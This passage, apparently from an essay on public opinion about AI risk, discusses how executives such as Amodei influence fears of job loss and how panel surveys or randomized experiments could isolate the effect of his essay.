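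Executives have still had some effect on how the public sees the risk. Amodei has been predicting for some time that AI could eliminate large numbers of white-collar jobs, so part of the fear of unemployment may come from him. News of an incident can also spread further because an executive discusses it.

A pollster could better estimate the effect of Amodei's essay by interviewing the same people before and after it appeared. Suppose concern rose by six points among those who had heard about the essay and by four among those who had not. The essay might explain the two-point difference, but not the four-point rise common to both groups, unless its message had reached the second group indirectly. Even the two-point difference would be uncertain evidence, because people who hear about such essays probably follow AI news more closely and would also have heard more about the incidents. Researchers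 could solve that problem by randomly assigning people to see a warning from Amodei, the same warning from a scientist with no stake in the industry, or a denial from Huang, then asking them all how likely they think the danger is.
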